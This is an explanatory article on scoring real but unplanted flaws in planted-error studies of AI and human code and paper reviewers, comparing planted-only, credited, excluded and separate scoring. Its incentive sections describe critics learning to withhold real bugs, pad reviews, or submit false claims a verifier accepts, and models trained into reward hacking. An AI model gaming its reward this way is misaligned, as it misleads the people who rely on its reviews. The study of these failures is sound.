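# Scoring real but unplanted flaws in planted-error studies

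## What is a planted-error study, and where do unplanted flaws come from?

A planted-error study measures how well a reviewer finds mistakes. Researchers put known flaws into a piece of work, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof or a scientific paper, and count how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer may be a human rater or an AI critic, meaning a model that reads the work and writes down what is wrong with it.

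Experimenters insert flaws into the work and record them, but the work usually contains other real flaws too. The inserted flaws are called *planted flaws*, and the others are called *unplanted flaws*. When a reviewer points to an unplanted flaw, the experimenters must decide how to score it, and that decision can greatly affect the reported results.

These studies bear on how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they rated highly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described the raters' ability to judge those answers as a basic limit on the method, since a rater who overlooks a bug rewards the answer that contains it.

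### The design, step by step

A planted-error study begins with *base material*, the work before anyone plants errors in it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces written by a large language model (LLM): ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 30 recent preprints by human researchers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning.

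The next step is to insert the errors. People can do this by hand, but most recent studies use an LLM. In the preprint study, a model read the source text of each paper and proposed a single edit, for example changing a sum in a formula to a product. Software accepted the edit only if the old passage occurred exactly once, the new passage was different, the citation labels stayed the same and the paper still compiled. The experimenters planted 357 errors this way. Errors in program code can be checked more directly. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, had a model write five faulty variants of a working program and used the first one that compiled but failed a set of hidden tests.

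The experimenters then record what they changed. For each error, Song's records include the location, the original and altered text, the type and severity, a description and the correct answer. Such records form the *answer key*, which the experimenters use to score the review.

The reviewer receives the altered version without the key and returns a set of *flags*, each a single claim that something specific is wrong. Some studies also give reviewers a *clean copy*, a version with nothing planted, to see what they flag there.

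The last step is *matching*, or deciding whether a flag describes a flaw in the answer key. Song used a points formula. A flag earns three points for naming the same line as the record, or one for naming a line within five of it. It earns up to four more for sharing keywords with the record, and one more if the error type agrees. A flag with at least two points counts as a match. Zubeldia and colleagues instead gave each planted error and each review to three LLM judges from different companies and took the majority vote.

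### Why researchers plant flaws

Researchers plant errors mainly so that they know some of the flaws a reviewer should find. If a reviewer finds three flaws in an unaltered program, nobody can tell whether three is good, because nobody knows how many there were. If the experimenters planted ten, they can at least count how many of those the reviewer missed. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI gave further reasons: human raters struggle to check obscure claims about unaltered code and to notice serious problems that a critique left out, and many unaltered answers contain no severe flaw.

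Planting also lets researchers control how hard the errors are to find, though it can take several attempts. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found his first set so basic that current models caught nearly all of them. He made the test harder partly by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) automatically discarded any error that the model that wrote it could later find in the altered paper. GPT 5 generated 9,154 errors for that study, and only 632 passed the filters for validity and difficulty.

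A third benefit of planting errors is that judges agree more closely. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, judges used a key to decide whether a review had caught a planted error, and their votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation fell to between 0.32 and 0.58 when they decided whether a general complaint about a clean copy was right, with only their own reading of the paper to go on.

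However, planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared the two in code that describes computer hardware. Its twelve AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other models had produced while writing code, but only 9 of 504 planted bugs in the same designs. McAleese and colleagues found the opposite. The bugs their contractors planted were harder to catch, and more severe on average, than bugs that raters had already found in ordinary answers. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the ordinary set included only bugs that someone had already caught. In either case, a reviewer's score on planted flaws may not predict how well it catches flaws in normal work.

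### The basic measures, on a small example

Suppose the base material is a Python function that averages customer ratings, and an experimenter has changed one line of it:

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    """Return the average rating, or 0 if there are no ratings."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(ratings) - 1):
        total += ratings[i]
    return total / len(ratings)
```

The planted flaw, and the only entry in the answer key, is the "- 1" in the fourth line, an off-by-one error that makes the loop stop before the last rating. For ratings of 2, 4 and 6, the function returns 2 instead of the correct average, 4. The function also has an unplanted flaw, a bug that existed before the experimenter edited the code. When given an empty list, it divides by zero and crashes, although it is documented to return 0.

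A reviewer might return five flags:

| Flag | Kind of flag | In the answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| The loop leaves out the last rating. | Planted flaw | Yes |
| An empty list causes a division by zero; the function should return 0. | Unplanted flaw | No |
| Python's built-in sum would be shorter than this loop. | Nitpick | No |
| The division drops the fraction, so 3.5 becomes 3. | False claim | No |
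| The function handles the length of the list wrongly. | Vague | Unclear |

A *nitpick* is a flag that is true but too minor to matter. The claim about fractions is false because this kind of division keeps the fraction in current versions of Python. The vague flag could refer to the loop, which misuses the list's length, or to the last line, which divides by that length.

A *hit* is a flag that counts as correct, and a *miss* is a flaw that no flag describes. A *false alarm* is a flag that describes no real flaw, although some studies use the term for every *unmatched flag*, meaning any flag that corresponds to nothing in the answer key. Two ratios summarise a review:

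- *Precision* = flags that count as correct ÷ all flags
- *Sensitivity*, also called recall = flaws caught ÷ all flaws on the list

Sensitivity here is 1 out of 1 against the answer key. Precision is 1 out of 5 if only the planted flaw counts and 2 out of 5 if the crash counts as well, with the vague flag still undecided. A cautious reviewer who submitted only the flag about the empty list would have found a genuine bug but would score zero on sensitivity.

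False claims are common enough to need their own category. According to *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026), models asked to repair code repeatedly are so prone to finding bugs that they break working programs. The AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rejected correct hardware designs about 22% of the time.

The matching step can count vague flags as catches. Under Song's formula, a flag that names the loop's line earns three points for location alone, so a comment saying only that the line looks wrong would count. The formula can also credit a flag about a different flaw. A correct flag about the empty list, placed on the last line of the function, earns one point because it is two lines below the planted error. With one more point from shared keywords or a matching error type, it would count as a catch of the off-by-one error. Song acknowledged that the matcher can credit a flag that does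 not identify the error, and nobody audited its accuracy by hand.

Judges who read for meaning can do better, though their instructions need testing. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) mixed sham defects with the real ones that AI judges had to look for in each review. The first wording led the judges to credit too many shams in one test condition. After Farrag specified how closely a flag had to match a defect, they credited 26 of 2,256 shams and still recognised 3,362 of 3,384 genuine descriptions that he had inserted into the reviews as a check.

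### Where unplanted flaws come from

Much of the base material already contained errors before any were planted. This is easy to see when a model wrote it, as in Song's study, since models make mistakes in ordinary use. Testing the code first catches only the errors that the tests cover. The original rating function would have passed any set of tests that did not include an empty list.

Published papers by human authors also contain unplanted flaws. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an LLM checker over 2,500 papers from leading AI journals and conferences and counted an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, just over half of them in mathematics or formulas. This estimate depends on the checker, but it suggests that few base papers are flawless. Xi and colleagues used only papers accepted by a major conference, because a model might otherwise find a significant existing mistake and lose credit for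 missing the planted one. Peer review reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. Occasionally, researchers keep the existing flaws on purpose. For *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with both human and machine errors, researchers instructed a model to add exactly one new bug and leave every existing human bug in place.

The insertion itself can create flaws that nobody meant to add. For example, if the rating function originally had a line returning 0 for an empty list, a model asked to plant an off-by-one error might rewrite the whole function and lose that line. The record would then list the off-by-one error in the loop but omit the crash on an empty list, although the experiment caused both. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of fault injection in the cloud software OpenStack, reported that an LLM could make several changes in meaning at once or replace too much of the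 original code. It recommended letting experimenters ask for a single change and forbid unrelated rewrites. Zubeldia and colleagues' checks keep each edit in one place, but they do not test whether it creates more than one flaw.

A small edit to a paper can affect passages far from the sentence it changes. For example, Xi and colleagues noted that changing the stated purpose of an algorithm might make a later statement about its running time wrong. They therefore asked a model to list every passage that the planted error affected, and they added those passages to the answer key. A reviewer who noticed the problem only in one of those other passages could still get credit.

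Other disputes are about the requirements. If the words "or 0 if there are no ratings" were deleted from the function's description, it would no longer be obvious that the crash is a flaw. One programmer might want a 0, while another might prefer an error to a made-up number. *TestJack* (2026), a system for auditing coding benchmarks, does not treat code as defective for behaving differently from a reference solution if the code still satisfies the specification. This rule works only where the specification covers the case, and the shortened description does not cover a function call with no ratings.

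Whether a reviewer can recognize a flaw also depends on whose requirements the reviewer has seen. In the classroom study by Pădurean and colleagues, one student was supposed to ask for code that sorts part of a list but asked for code that reverses it. The model's program did what the prompt said and failed the task. Farrag created the same kind of mismatch in 47 software design documents by planting conflicts with requirements that appeared only in a separate conversation. One document gave commands five minutes to expire, which looks fine to someone reading only the document, but the developer had asked for 60 seconds. An AI reviewer caught 416 of 423 such conflicts when it had the conversation, and the same model caught 1 without it.

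### Why the answer key is incomplete

The answer key lists the errors the experimenters planted, which they record as they plant them. To list everything wrong with the material, experts would have to read it all closely and agree on what they found, which is the labour that planting is meant to avoid. Song stated explicitly that the records are a set of planted errors, not a full inventory of defects. The study still counted every flag that didn't match a planted error as a false positive, including any that correctly described a defect already in the material.

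The flags outside the key can far outnumber those inside it. In Litvak's study, the most successful system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and made 512 comments. That is about 51 comments per paper, and each paper had only ten planted errors. A single AI reviewer in Farrag's study returned 23 findings per document on average, and about 18 of them matched no planted defect. Neither author determined how many of the extra comments were right.

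Clean copies have no planted flaws but may still have unplanted ones, so a flag on a clean copy is not necessarily a false positive. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore had their judges sort flags on the clean copies into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases.

The key can also contain invalid entries. When researchers checked a sample of the *FLAWS* errors by hand, they accepted 57 of 59 that GPT 5 had inserted and 53 of 59 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rest restated assumptions or pointed to limitations that the paper already had. A reviewer who correctly ignores such an entry is marked as having missed an error. Invalid entries are a modest problem for sensitivity, and researchers can estimate its size by checking a sample of the key. Precision takes much more work to measure. Litvak concluded that his benchmark could not measure it until experts had checked every flag by hand.

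## Should a real but unplanted flaw count as a hit, a false alarm or neither?

Experimenters have four main ways to score a flag that describes a real but unplanted flaw. Under *planted-only scoring*, every flag that doesn't match a planted flaw counts as a false alarm, even if it turns out to be right. Under *credited scoring*, a verified unplanted flaw counts as a hit. Under *excluded scoring*, experimenters remove the flag from the count, so it doesn't affect the reviewer's score. Under *separate reporting*, they publish separate figures for planted flaws caught, verified unplanted flaws, nitpicks and false claims.

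### The formulas

Suppose a critic raises *n* flags, of which *h* match a planted flaw and *u* = *n* − *h* do not. Let *v* be the share of unmatched flags that describe real flaws, which researchers estimate by checking flags after the review. The answer key lists *k* planted flaws, and the critics in the study together found *w* different unplanted flaws.

| Rule | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
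| Planted-only | h / n | h / k |
| Credited | (h + v·u) / n | h / k, or (h + v·u) / (k + w) |
| Excluded | h / (n − v·u) | h / k |
| Separate reporting | No single figure; each kind of flag has its own count | h / k |

The planted-only formulas are the usual ones for benchmarks with an answer key, such as *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), a test of AI code review on Python projects.

The table assumes that no two flags describe the same flaw. If two do, both flags count towards precision, but the flaw counts only once towards sensitivity. In *Beyond Code Reasoning*, Kamba, Murakami and Sannai (2026) tested an AI auditor on software for the Ethereum blockchain, and 19 of its flags matched the 15 vulnerabilities on their list. They used 19 to calculate precision and 15 to calculate recall (sensitivity).

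Sensitivity to planted flaws is the same under every rule, because the formula h / k contains only planted flaws. Credited scoring also allows a second version, which adds the unplanted flaws, *w*, to the numerator and denominator. That version tends to be too high, because *w* leaves out every flaw that nobody flagged.

Precision does depend on the rule. Credited precision equals h/n + v × (1 − h/n). Since v cannot be negative, planted-only precision (h/n) is a lower bound on the share of flags that are right. The bound can be very loose. In Song's study, the condition with the highest overall score had a planted-only precision of 28.6%. Nobody checked the unmatched flags, so the true share could be anything from 28.6% to 100%. Even the lower limit assumes that the matched flags describe the planted errors, which Song's points formula did not guarantee.

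Excluded precision is at least as high as the planted-only figure and at most as high as the credited one. All three formulas rise with h/n, so if *v* were the same for every critic (and below 100%), they would rank the critics in the same order. The order can change only if the critics differ in how often their unmatched flags are right. Researchers who check one critic's flags and apply the resulting *v* to all the others will correct the precision figures but leave the ranking unchanged.

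### Two critics scored under each rule

Suppose experimenters plant 100 bugs in some code and give it to two critics. Critic A flags many possible bugs and critic B flags few. Experts then check every flag.

| Kind of flag | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 60 | 50 |
| Real unplanted bug | 90 | 5 |
| Nitpick | 20 | 5 |
| False claim | 30 | 20 |
| All flags | 200 | 80 |

If nitpicks count as wrong, the scores are as follows:

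| Measure | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to planted bugs | 60% | 50% |
| Planted-only precision | 60/200 = 30% | 50/80 = 62.5% |
| Credited precision | 150/200 = 75% | 55/80 ≈ 69% |
| Excluded precision | 60/110 ≈ 55% | 50/75 ≈ 67% |

Critic B looks twice as precise as A under planted-only scoring, but A is more precise under credited scoring. The order reverses because *v* is 64% for A (90 of 140 unmatched flags are right) and only 17% for B (5 of 30). The ranking by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, also reverses. Using sensitivity to planted bugs in both cases, F1 is 40% for A and 56% for B with planted-only precision, and 67% for A and 58% for B with credited precision.

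Excluded scoring ranks B ahead of A again. It removes A's 90 correct flags on unplanted bugs but keeps all 50 of A's nitpicks and false claims, some of which A may have made while searching for those bugs. B loses five correct flags and keeps 25 wrong ones.

Separate reporting means listing the four counts for each critic without picking a winner. The counts show that A found 95 more real bugs than B but also made 15 more nitpicks and 10 more false claims. Most programmers would probably accept that trade, although someone with time to read only 80 comments might not.

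The broader version of credited sensitivity separates the critics much further. Both critics found three of the same unplanted bugs, so together they found 90 + 5 − 3 = 92 different ones, making 192 known bugs in total. A caught 150 of these (78%) and B caught 55 (29%). B's score depends on which other critics took part, because if B had been the only one, there would be 105 known bugs and its sensitivity would be 52%.

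Precision also depends on how many bugs the experimenters planted. Suppose they had planted 50, and each critic had caught half as many planted bugs but raised the same other flags. A's planted-only precision would drop from 30% to 18% and B's from 62.5% to 45%, although neither critic had become any worse.

In ordinary work there are no planted errors, so every flag is unmatched and the share that is right is *v*. If the two critics made the same unmatched flags on the unaltered code, 64% of A's flags would be right, compared with only 17% of B's. Almost all of B's correct flags in the experiment were for planted bugs.

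### Arguments for and against each rule

The right choice depends on what the researchers want to know. A company that relies on human raters may want to know whether they can catch a certain kind of flaw, such as a subtle off-by-one error. Sensitivity to planted flaws measures this, however the researchers score the unmatched flags. A programmer who has to read a critic's comments wants to know whether to trust them, and that depends on how often the critic's flags are right.

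Planted-only precision answers neither question well, because it measures how closely a critic's flags agree with a list. The F1 score in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a comparison of AI models with the security scanner Snyk Code, has the same limit because it treats the scanner's findings as the answer key. The report notes that a model with a lower score could still be more accurate if some of its unmatched findings are valid.

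The main advantage of planted-only scoring is that nobody has to judge the unmatched flags. With a fixed matching procedure, the same flag always gets the same score, which matters especially when the score is a training signal. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a security exercise in which the model had to trigger one specified bug. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of other ways, so the reward had to ignore real crashes unrelated to the target. The developers considered LLM judges unsuitable because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs. The target bugs were natural rather than planted, but as in planted-only scoring, only the specified flaw counted.

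That reasoning works when the task names its target. But a reviewer told to find whatever is wrong is following instructions by reporting an unlisted bug, and planted-only scoring still counts the report as an error. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared AI code reviews with 882 reference comments, generated by comparing each program with a single reference solution. Such a list cannot cover every valid concern. They therefore did not report precision, arguing that it would be misleading to treat unmatched comments as false positives.

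Reporting only recall avoids a misleading number but leaves the amount of noise unknown. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeReviewBench* that a tool can do well on recall alone by commenting a lot, or on precision alone by saying almost nothing. The balance between the two also affected which of 15 AI review tools ranked highest. Ten made the top five on at least one of five measures ranging from pure precision to pure recall. Greptile came second on precision but missed the top five on F1.

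Publishing the number of flags next to the recall figure, as Luo and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. In one of their test configurations, the best method matched 129 reference comments and produced 394 comments in total. A plain review of the code changes matched 99 and produced 376. The better method matched 30% more reference comments while producing only 5% more comments, so its higher recall did not come only from commenting more. Readers still can't tell from these figures how many of the other comments were right.

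Credited scoring comes closest to what the programmer wants to know, since a correct comment is useful whether or not an experimenter planted the bug. But the score then depends on a second judgement, made without an answer key. If the verifier accepts ten of B's false claims, B's credited precision rises from 69% to 81% and overtakes A's. Credited precision also doesn't measure performance on the planted bugs. If A had missed all of them and made only its other 140 flags, it would still score 64%.

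Excluded scoring helps keep a study on its subject. Critics differ in how thoroughly they search the base material for existing flaws, which may be irrelevant to a study of off-by-one errors. The rule is also fair in one limited sense, since no critic loses points for reporting a real flaw. But it takes as much checking as credited scoring, because the experimenters have to verify a flag before they can exclude it. It then discards what they learned, which for critic A means ignoring 90 of the 150 real bugs it found.

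*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used a rule close to exclusion. Its answer key consisted of comments that human reviewers had made on real code changes, and an LLM judge sorted each AI comment into one of three groups. "Confirmed" comments raised the same issue as a human reviewer, "plausible" comments were factually correct but absent from the key, and "fabricated" comments made a false claim or referred to code the AI had not seen. Plausible comments did not count as hallucinations, because human reviews are not exhaustive, and they incurred a small penalty only when they exceeded a threshold of 0.70. Even without the penalty, they could lower the score slightly, because one term in the formula divided confirmed comments by all comments.

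A study can give unplanted flaws their own label and still count them against the reviewer. *iCodeReviewer* (2025), a study of AI review for security problems, labels a comment "uncertain" if it points to a security issue other than the intended one. Its measure of helpful comments keeps uncertain comments in the denominator instead of excluding them, so each one lowers the score as much as a misleading comment would. The study does leave them out of its separate figure for misleading comments.

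Reporting the four counts separately preserves the most information, because a reader can use them to work out the score under any of the other rules but can't recover them from a single precision figure. Kamba and colleagues came close to this by publishing three precision figures for the same 72 findings: 26.4% matched a vulnerability on the official list, 59.7% were useful by a broader definition, and 66.7% were not false positives. A reader who saw only the lowest figure would think that about three in four findings were wrong, although only a third were false positives.

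Separate reporting doesn't produce the single number that people often need, for instance to rank tools or train a model. To get one, someone has to decide how many false claims to accept for each extra bug found. Separate reporting leaves that decision to the reader, who may know the consequences of each kind of error better than the experimenters do. It also requires more labels than the other rules, including labels that distinguish real flaws from nitpicks.

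### How should nitpicks count?

A nitpick is true, so it isn't strictly a false alarm. But if it counts as a hit, a critic can raise its score by commenting on spacing and variable names.

In the example, counting nitpicks as real flaws changes the margins between A and B but not their order. Credited precision rises to 85% for A (170/200) and 75% for B (60/80). Excluded scoring now removes nitpicks along with the other unplanted flaws, which gives a precision of 67% for A (60/90) and 71% for B (50/70) and shrinks B's lead from 12 percentage points to 5. Planted-only precision does not change, because that rule already treats every unmatched flag the same way.

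The boundary between a nitpick and a real flaw can still decide whether A or B has higher precision. Suppose nitpicks count as wrong. Reasonable experts could easily disagree about 13 of A's 90 real unplanted bugs. If a stricter expert reclassifies those 13 as nitpicks but none of B's, A's credited precision falls to 68.5%, just below B's 68.75%.

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, treated both nitpicks and invented problems as false alarms. They had consulted 50 experienced reviewers at a large technology company, who most wanted a tool to catch critical bugs but also stressed that irrelevant comments damage trust. One view was that a single false positive can be enough to damage it. Their system therefore has an LLM score each comment from 1 to 7 on whether it is a nitpick and, separately, on whether the problem is fake, and discards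 any comment that scores 4 or lower on either scale.

Counting invented bugs and nitpicks together as false alarms is sensible when designing a tool, since both waste the reader's time. It is less useful for diagnosis, because the combined rate doesn't show which problem needs fixing. A critic that invents bugs has misread the code, while one that nitpicks has read it correctly but misjudged what matters.

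Many real flaws may not be worth reporting. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search 20 software projects for bugs and compared the results with the bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. A panel of AI judges confirmed as real 84% of the findings that matched none of those fixes. Yet the researchers estimated that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid findings would stay unfixed for at least ten years.

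Not all of those were necessarily nitpicks, since maintainers also leave bugs unfixed because they have never noticed them or have more urgent work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own benchmark, which counts a suggestion as useful if the developer acts on it. A suggestion that the developer valued but chose not to act on gets the same score as a wrong one.

Experimenters should apply the same standard to planted and unplanted flaws. Of the 150 errors planted in Song's study, 60 were minor. If a study counts such errors as hits but dismisses equally minor unplanted ones as nitpicks, similar observations can get opposite scores. Experimenters can avoid this by setting a minimum severity before they plant any errors and having the same people apply it to all the flaws without knowing which were planted.

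### When does it pay to report a flaw?

A scoring rule also affects a critic's behaviour when it is used to reward the critic, in training or in a competition. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, found that systems for detecting security vulnerabilities are already rewarded using annotated labels as an answer key, because running the code often doesn't reliably reveal a vulnerability. One such system gets a higher reward when the lines it flags overlap with the labelled ones.

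Suppose a critic earns 1 point for a hit, loses *c* points for a false alarm and gets nothing for staying silent. It can raise a flag that has probability *x* of matching a planted flaw, *y* of describing a real unplanted flaw and *z* of being false, with *x* + *y* + *z* = 1. Assume that matching is perfect but the verifier is not, and that it accepts a real unplanted flaw with probability *s* and a false claim with probability *e*.

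Under planted-only scoring, the critic gains 1 point with probability *x* and loses *c* points with probability 1 − *x*. Reporting pays on average if x − c(1 − x) is above zero, which simplifies to x > c / (1 + c). The same reasoning gives the conditions for the other two rules:

| Rule | Reporting pays when |
|---|---|
| Planted-only | x > c / (1 + c) |
| Credited | x + s·y + e·z > c / (1 + c) |
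| Excluded | x > c × [(1 − s)·y + (1 − e)·z] |

Separate reporting creates no incentive until someone attaches points to the four counts.

The function that averages customer ratings crashes on an empty list. Suppose a critic is certain that the crash is a real bug but sees only a 10% chance that the experimenters planted it. A hit earns one point and a false alarm loses one. Under planted-only scoring, reporting the crash earns an average of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so the critic scores better by not reporting it, no matter how likely the bug is to be real.

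Under credited scoring, with a verifier that accepts 80% of real unplanted flaws, the same report has an 82% chance of counting as a hit. It earns 0.64 points on average, so the critic should submit it.

Excluding real unplanted flaws from the score gives the critic a weaker incentive to report the bug. With a perfect verifier, the report earns 0.1 points on average, because it can only match a planted flaw or be excluded. With the 80% verifier, the average falls to −0.08. Reporting raises the critic's expected score only if the verifier recognises at least about 89% of real unplanted flaws. If the critic is sure that nobody planted the bug, reporting it can never raise the score.

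Any of this can happen without the critic thinking about the experimenters, because training favours whatever gets higher reward. If planted flaws have a recognisable style, such as a single changed symbol, the critic may learn to report only flaws in that style.

Wrong labels have had a comparable effect in a related system. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), an AI agent revised a set of vulnerability detectors using feedback from an AI critic, which marked findings it considered false positives. Of the 665 findings that the agent eliminated in response, 97 were real vulnerabilities that the critic had mislabeled. Planted-only scoring would likewise label every real unplanted flaw a false positive.

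Credited scoring has the opposite weakness. A claim that the critic knows to be false still raises the critic's expected score if *e* is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the verifier would have to accept more than half of such claims. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, it would have to accept more than 20%, and with no penalty, any chance of acceptance makes the claim worth trying. Excluded scoring does not have this problem, because a false claim that the verifier accepts is left out of the count.

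Experimenters can limit the problem by choosing a penalty c that puts the threshold c / (1 + c) above the verifier's acceptance rate for false claims and below its rate for real flaws. If those rates are 30% and 80%, any penalty between about 0.43 and 4 points will work. But these rates are averages, and a critic that learns which false claims are most convincing can focus on those and have far more than 30% of them accepted.

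The thresholds change if the critic's reward is its precision or F1 score. An extra flag raises expected precision only if its chance of counting as correct exceeds the critic's current precision, which under planted-only scoring is 30% for critic A and 62.5% for B. Planted-only F1 equals 2h / (n + k), and an extra flag raises it if the flag's chance of matching a planted error exceeds half the current F1, which is 20% for A and 28% for B. Under either reward, the critic with the higher score has more reason to hold back a doubtful flag.

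In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models under a condition of this kind. The models read short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one planted change that caused a failure. A model could label the function correct and receive a fixed reward, whether or not that was right. Or it could label the function buggy and supply an input that exposed the bug, which earned a reward only if a checker found that the function and the original solution gave different outputs on that input. This amounts to planted-only scoring, since a bug already in the original would give the same output in both versions and earn no reward.

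The researchers predicted that models would keep reporting bugs if the chance of a successful report, multiplied by its reward, exceeded the fixed reward for answering "correct". This condition is a version of Chow's rule, a 1970 result about when to answer and when to abstain. Before this training, the two code models succeeded in 73.5% and 70.8% of their attempts to expose a bug, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be about 1.4 times the reward for the unchecked answer. The researchers tested the prediction in seven settings, which also included logic problems and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model giving up on honest answers. Many runs below it did, although some recovered because the model got better at proving its claims during training.

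Setting the reward for bug reports too high caused a different failure. When the expected reward for a report was three times the fixed reward, the two code models labeled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. The false reports received no reward, because no input can expose a bug in a correct program. The researchers' explanation is that training a model to call faulty programs "buggy" also shifted its answers about correct ones. So even with a reliable verifier, too high a reward for flags can lead to false claims. The models were small and gave one verdict per short program, so the exact numbers may not carry over to long reviews with many flags.

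Developers who use LLM judges have to guard against flooding as well. Zhang and colleagues warn that a company could manipulate their benchmark this way, among others, by having its tool give developers many low-effort suggestions in the hope that some count. *Sphinx* (2026), which trained a model to review code changes, describes review as especially prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the judge without doing the task well. It reduces the reward when the model's list of points is much longer than a reference list. This penalty discourages padding, but it depends only on length, so it would lower critic A's reward as much for 90 real unplanted bugs as for 90 invented ones.

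## How do researchers check whether an unplanted flaw is real?

Every scoring rule except planted-only scoring requires a verdict on each unmatched flag. Researchers match the flags to the answer key, merge duplicates, hide who made each flag, judge the unmatched ones and settle disagreements. They give a separate label to flags they can't reach a verdict on.

### Matching flags to the answer key

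How researchers match flags to listed flaws determines which flags need checking. In their audit of Ethereum software, Kamba and colleagues accepted a match only if the flag and the listed vulnerability had the same root cause and the same security impact. For example, one listed vulnerability was that some programs did not check whether a column number in incoming data was within bounds. A flag about that missing check matched, but one about columns that skipped a cryptographic check did not. It concerned the handling of the same data but had a different root cause.

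*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of AI code reviewers, uses a looser rule. A flag matches automatically if it names the right file, falls within five lines of the listed flaw and has a compatible type. An AI judge decides unclear cases and can count a flag as half a match. Like Song's formula, the automatic step can count a flag about a different nearby bug as a match.

Critic A from the earlier example made 200 flags, of which 60 described planted bugs and 90 described real unplanted ones. The table shows how A's scores change if the matcher gets ten flags wrong, each wrongly accepted flag gets credit for a planted bug that A had missed, and the later verification is perfect.

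| Matcher's error | Sensitivity to planted bugs | Planted-only precision | Credited precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| Rejects 10 correct descriptions of planted bugs | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Accepts 10 flags about real unplanted bugs | 70% | 35% | 75% |
| Accepts 10 false claims | 70% | 35% | 80% |

A matcher that is too strict makes planted bugs look like unplanted ones. This does not affect credited precision, because the verifier still marks the rejected flags as real. A matcher that is too loose can do more damage, because the false claims it accepts never reach the verifier. Researchers therefore need to check the accepted matches as well as the unmatched flags.

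*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes two checks of its AI matcher, which turned out to be slightly too strict. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing the matcher's decisions. They agreed with it on 48, and the other two were true matches that it had rejected. The researchers also reviewed every match it had accepted in the full study and found only one mistake.

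AI judges also agree more closely with human judges when they have a known flaw to look for, which judges of unmatched flags lack. Researchers often measure agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a code review benchmark, AI judges that decided whether a comment identified a known defect reached a kappa of 0.67 to 0.73 with human labels, while judges that scored the comment's general quality reached 0.55 to 0.60. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found a wider gap when judges chose the better of two reviews. Agreement was 0.53 to 0.62 when they counted known issues and 0.31 to 0.45 when they gave overall scores.

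### Merging duplicates

A critic may describe the same flaw several times. Song credited each planted error at most once per review, so a second correct flag about the same error can count as a false positive. Kumar also paired comments one to one, to stop several AI comments from getting credit for the same human comment.

Merging findings that share a root cause can change precision considerably. When Kamba and colleagues grouped their 72 findings this way, they got 39 clusters, and the share that matched the official list rose from 26.4% to 48.7%. Both counts had 19 matches, so the whole increase came from merging findings that matched nothing on the list.

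It makes sense to merge duplicate reports of the same flaw before anyone judges them. Otherwise one disputed flaw can take up several places in the sample, and a single mistaken verdict may count several times.

### Hiding who made each flag

Judges may favour a critic they know, so researchers remove the critic's name. For *RTLReviewBench*, two AI judges examined 1,309 cases in which an AI reviewer had correctly rejected a faulty hardware design. The judges saw the specification, the faulty and correct designs and the output of the failed simulation, but not which model had written the review. They labelled each review's explanation as grounded in the real defect, spurious or vague.

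Even with the names hidden, both judges rated explanations from their own model family more favourably, in one case by up to 9 percentage points. They may have responded to a familiar style or way of reasoning, which is much harder to hide than a name. The researchers limited this bias by choosing judges from different companies and having a third model break ties. A person then checked all 50 explanations labelled spurious and confirmed 48 of the labels.

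Hiding from judges whether a flag matched the answer key also helps, because a judge who knows that a flag is unmatched may be more suspicious of it. Researchers can reduce this risk by mixing in some flags that describe planted flaws.

### Settling disagreements

Judges should record their verdicts separately before discussing them, so that researchers can measure how much they disagreed. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), raters assessed 115 proposed code fixes and all agreed on 81 before any discussion. Nine of the disagreements were about whether to accept changes that went beyond the original problem, and only two were about whether the code worked.

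The raters then met to reach a consensus. The researchers kept two sets for testing an AI judge, one with all 115 fixes and one with the 81 clear cases. Having both sets is useful because a judge that does well on the clear cases may still do badly on those that people found hard.

### Keeping a label for undecided flags

Judges cannot settle every case by discussion, because a flag may be too vague to test or the material may not contain enough information. If they can only choose between "real" and "false", they have to guess in these cases.

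Researchers then have to decide how inconclusive findings affect the score. Paina and colleagues excluded them when calculating the share of valid findings. That share is accurate only if the same proportion of the excluded findings are real, which may not be true if subtle flaws are harder to confirm.

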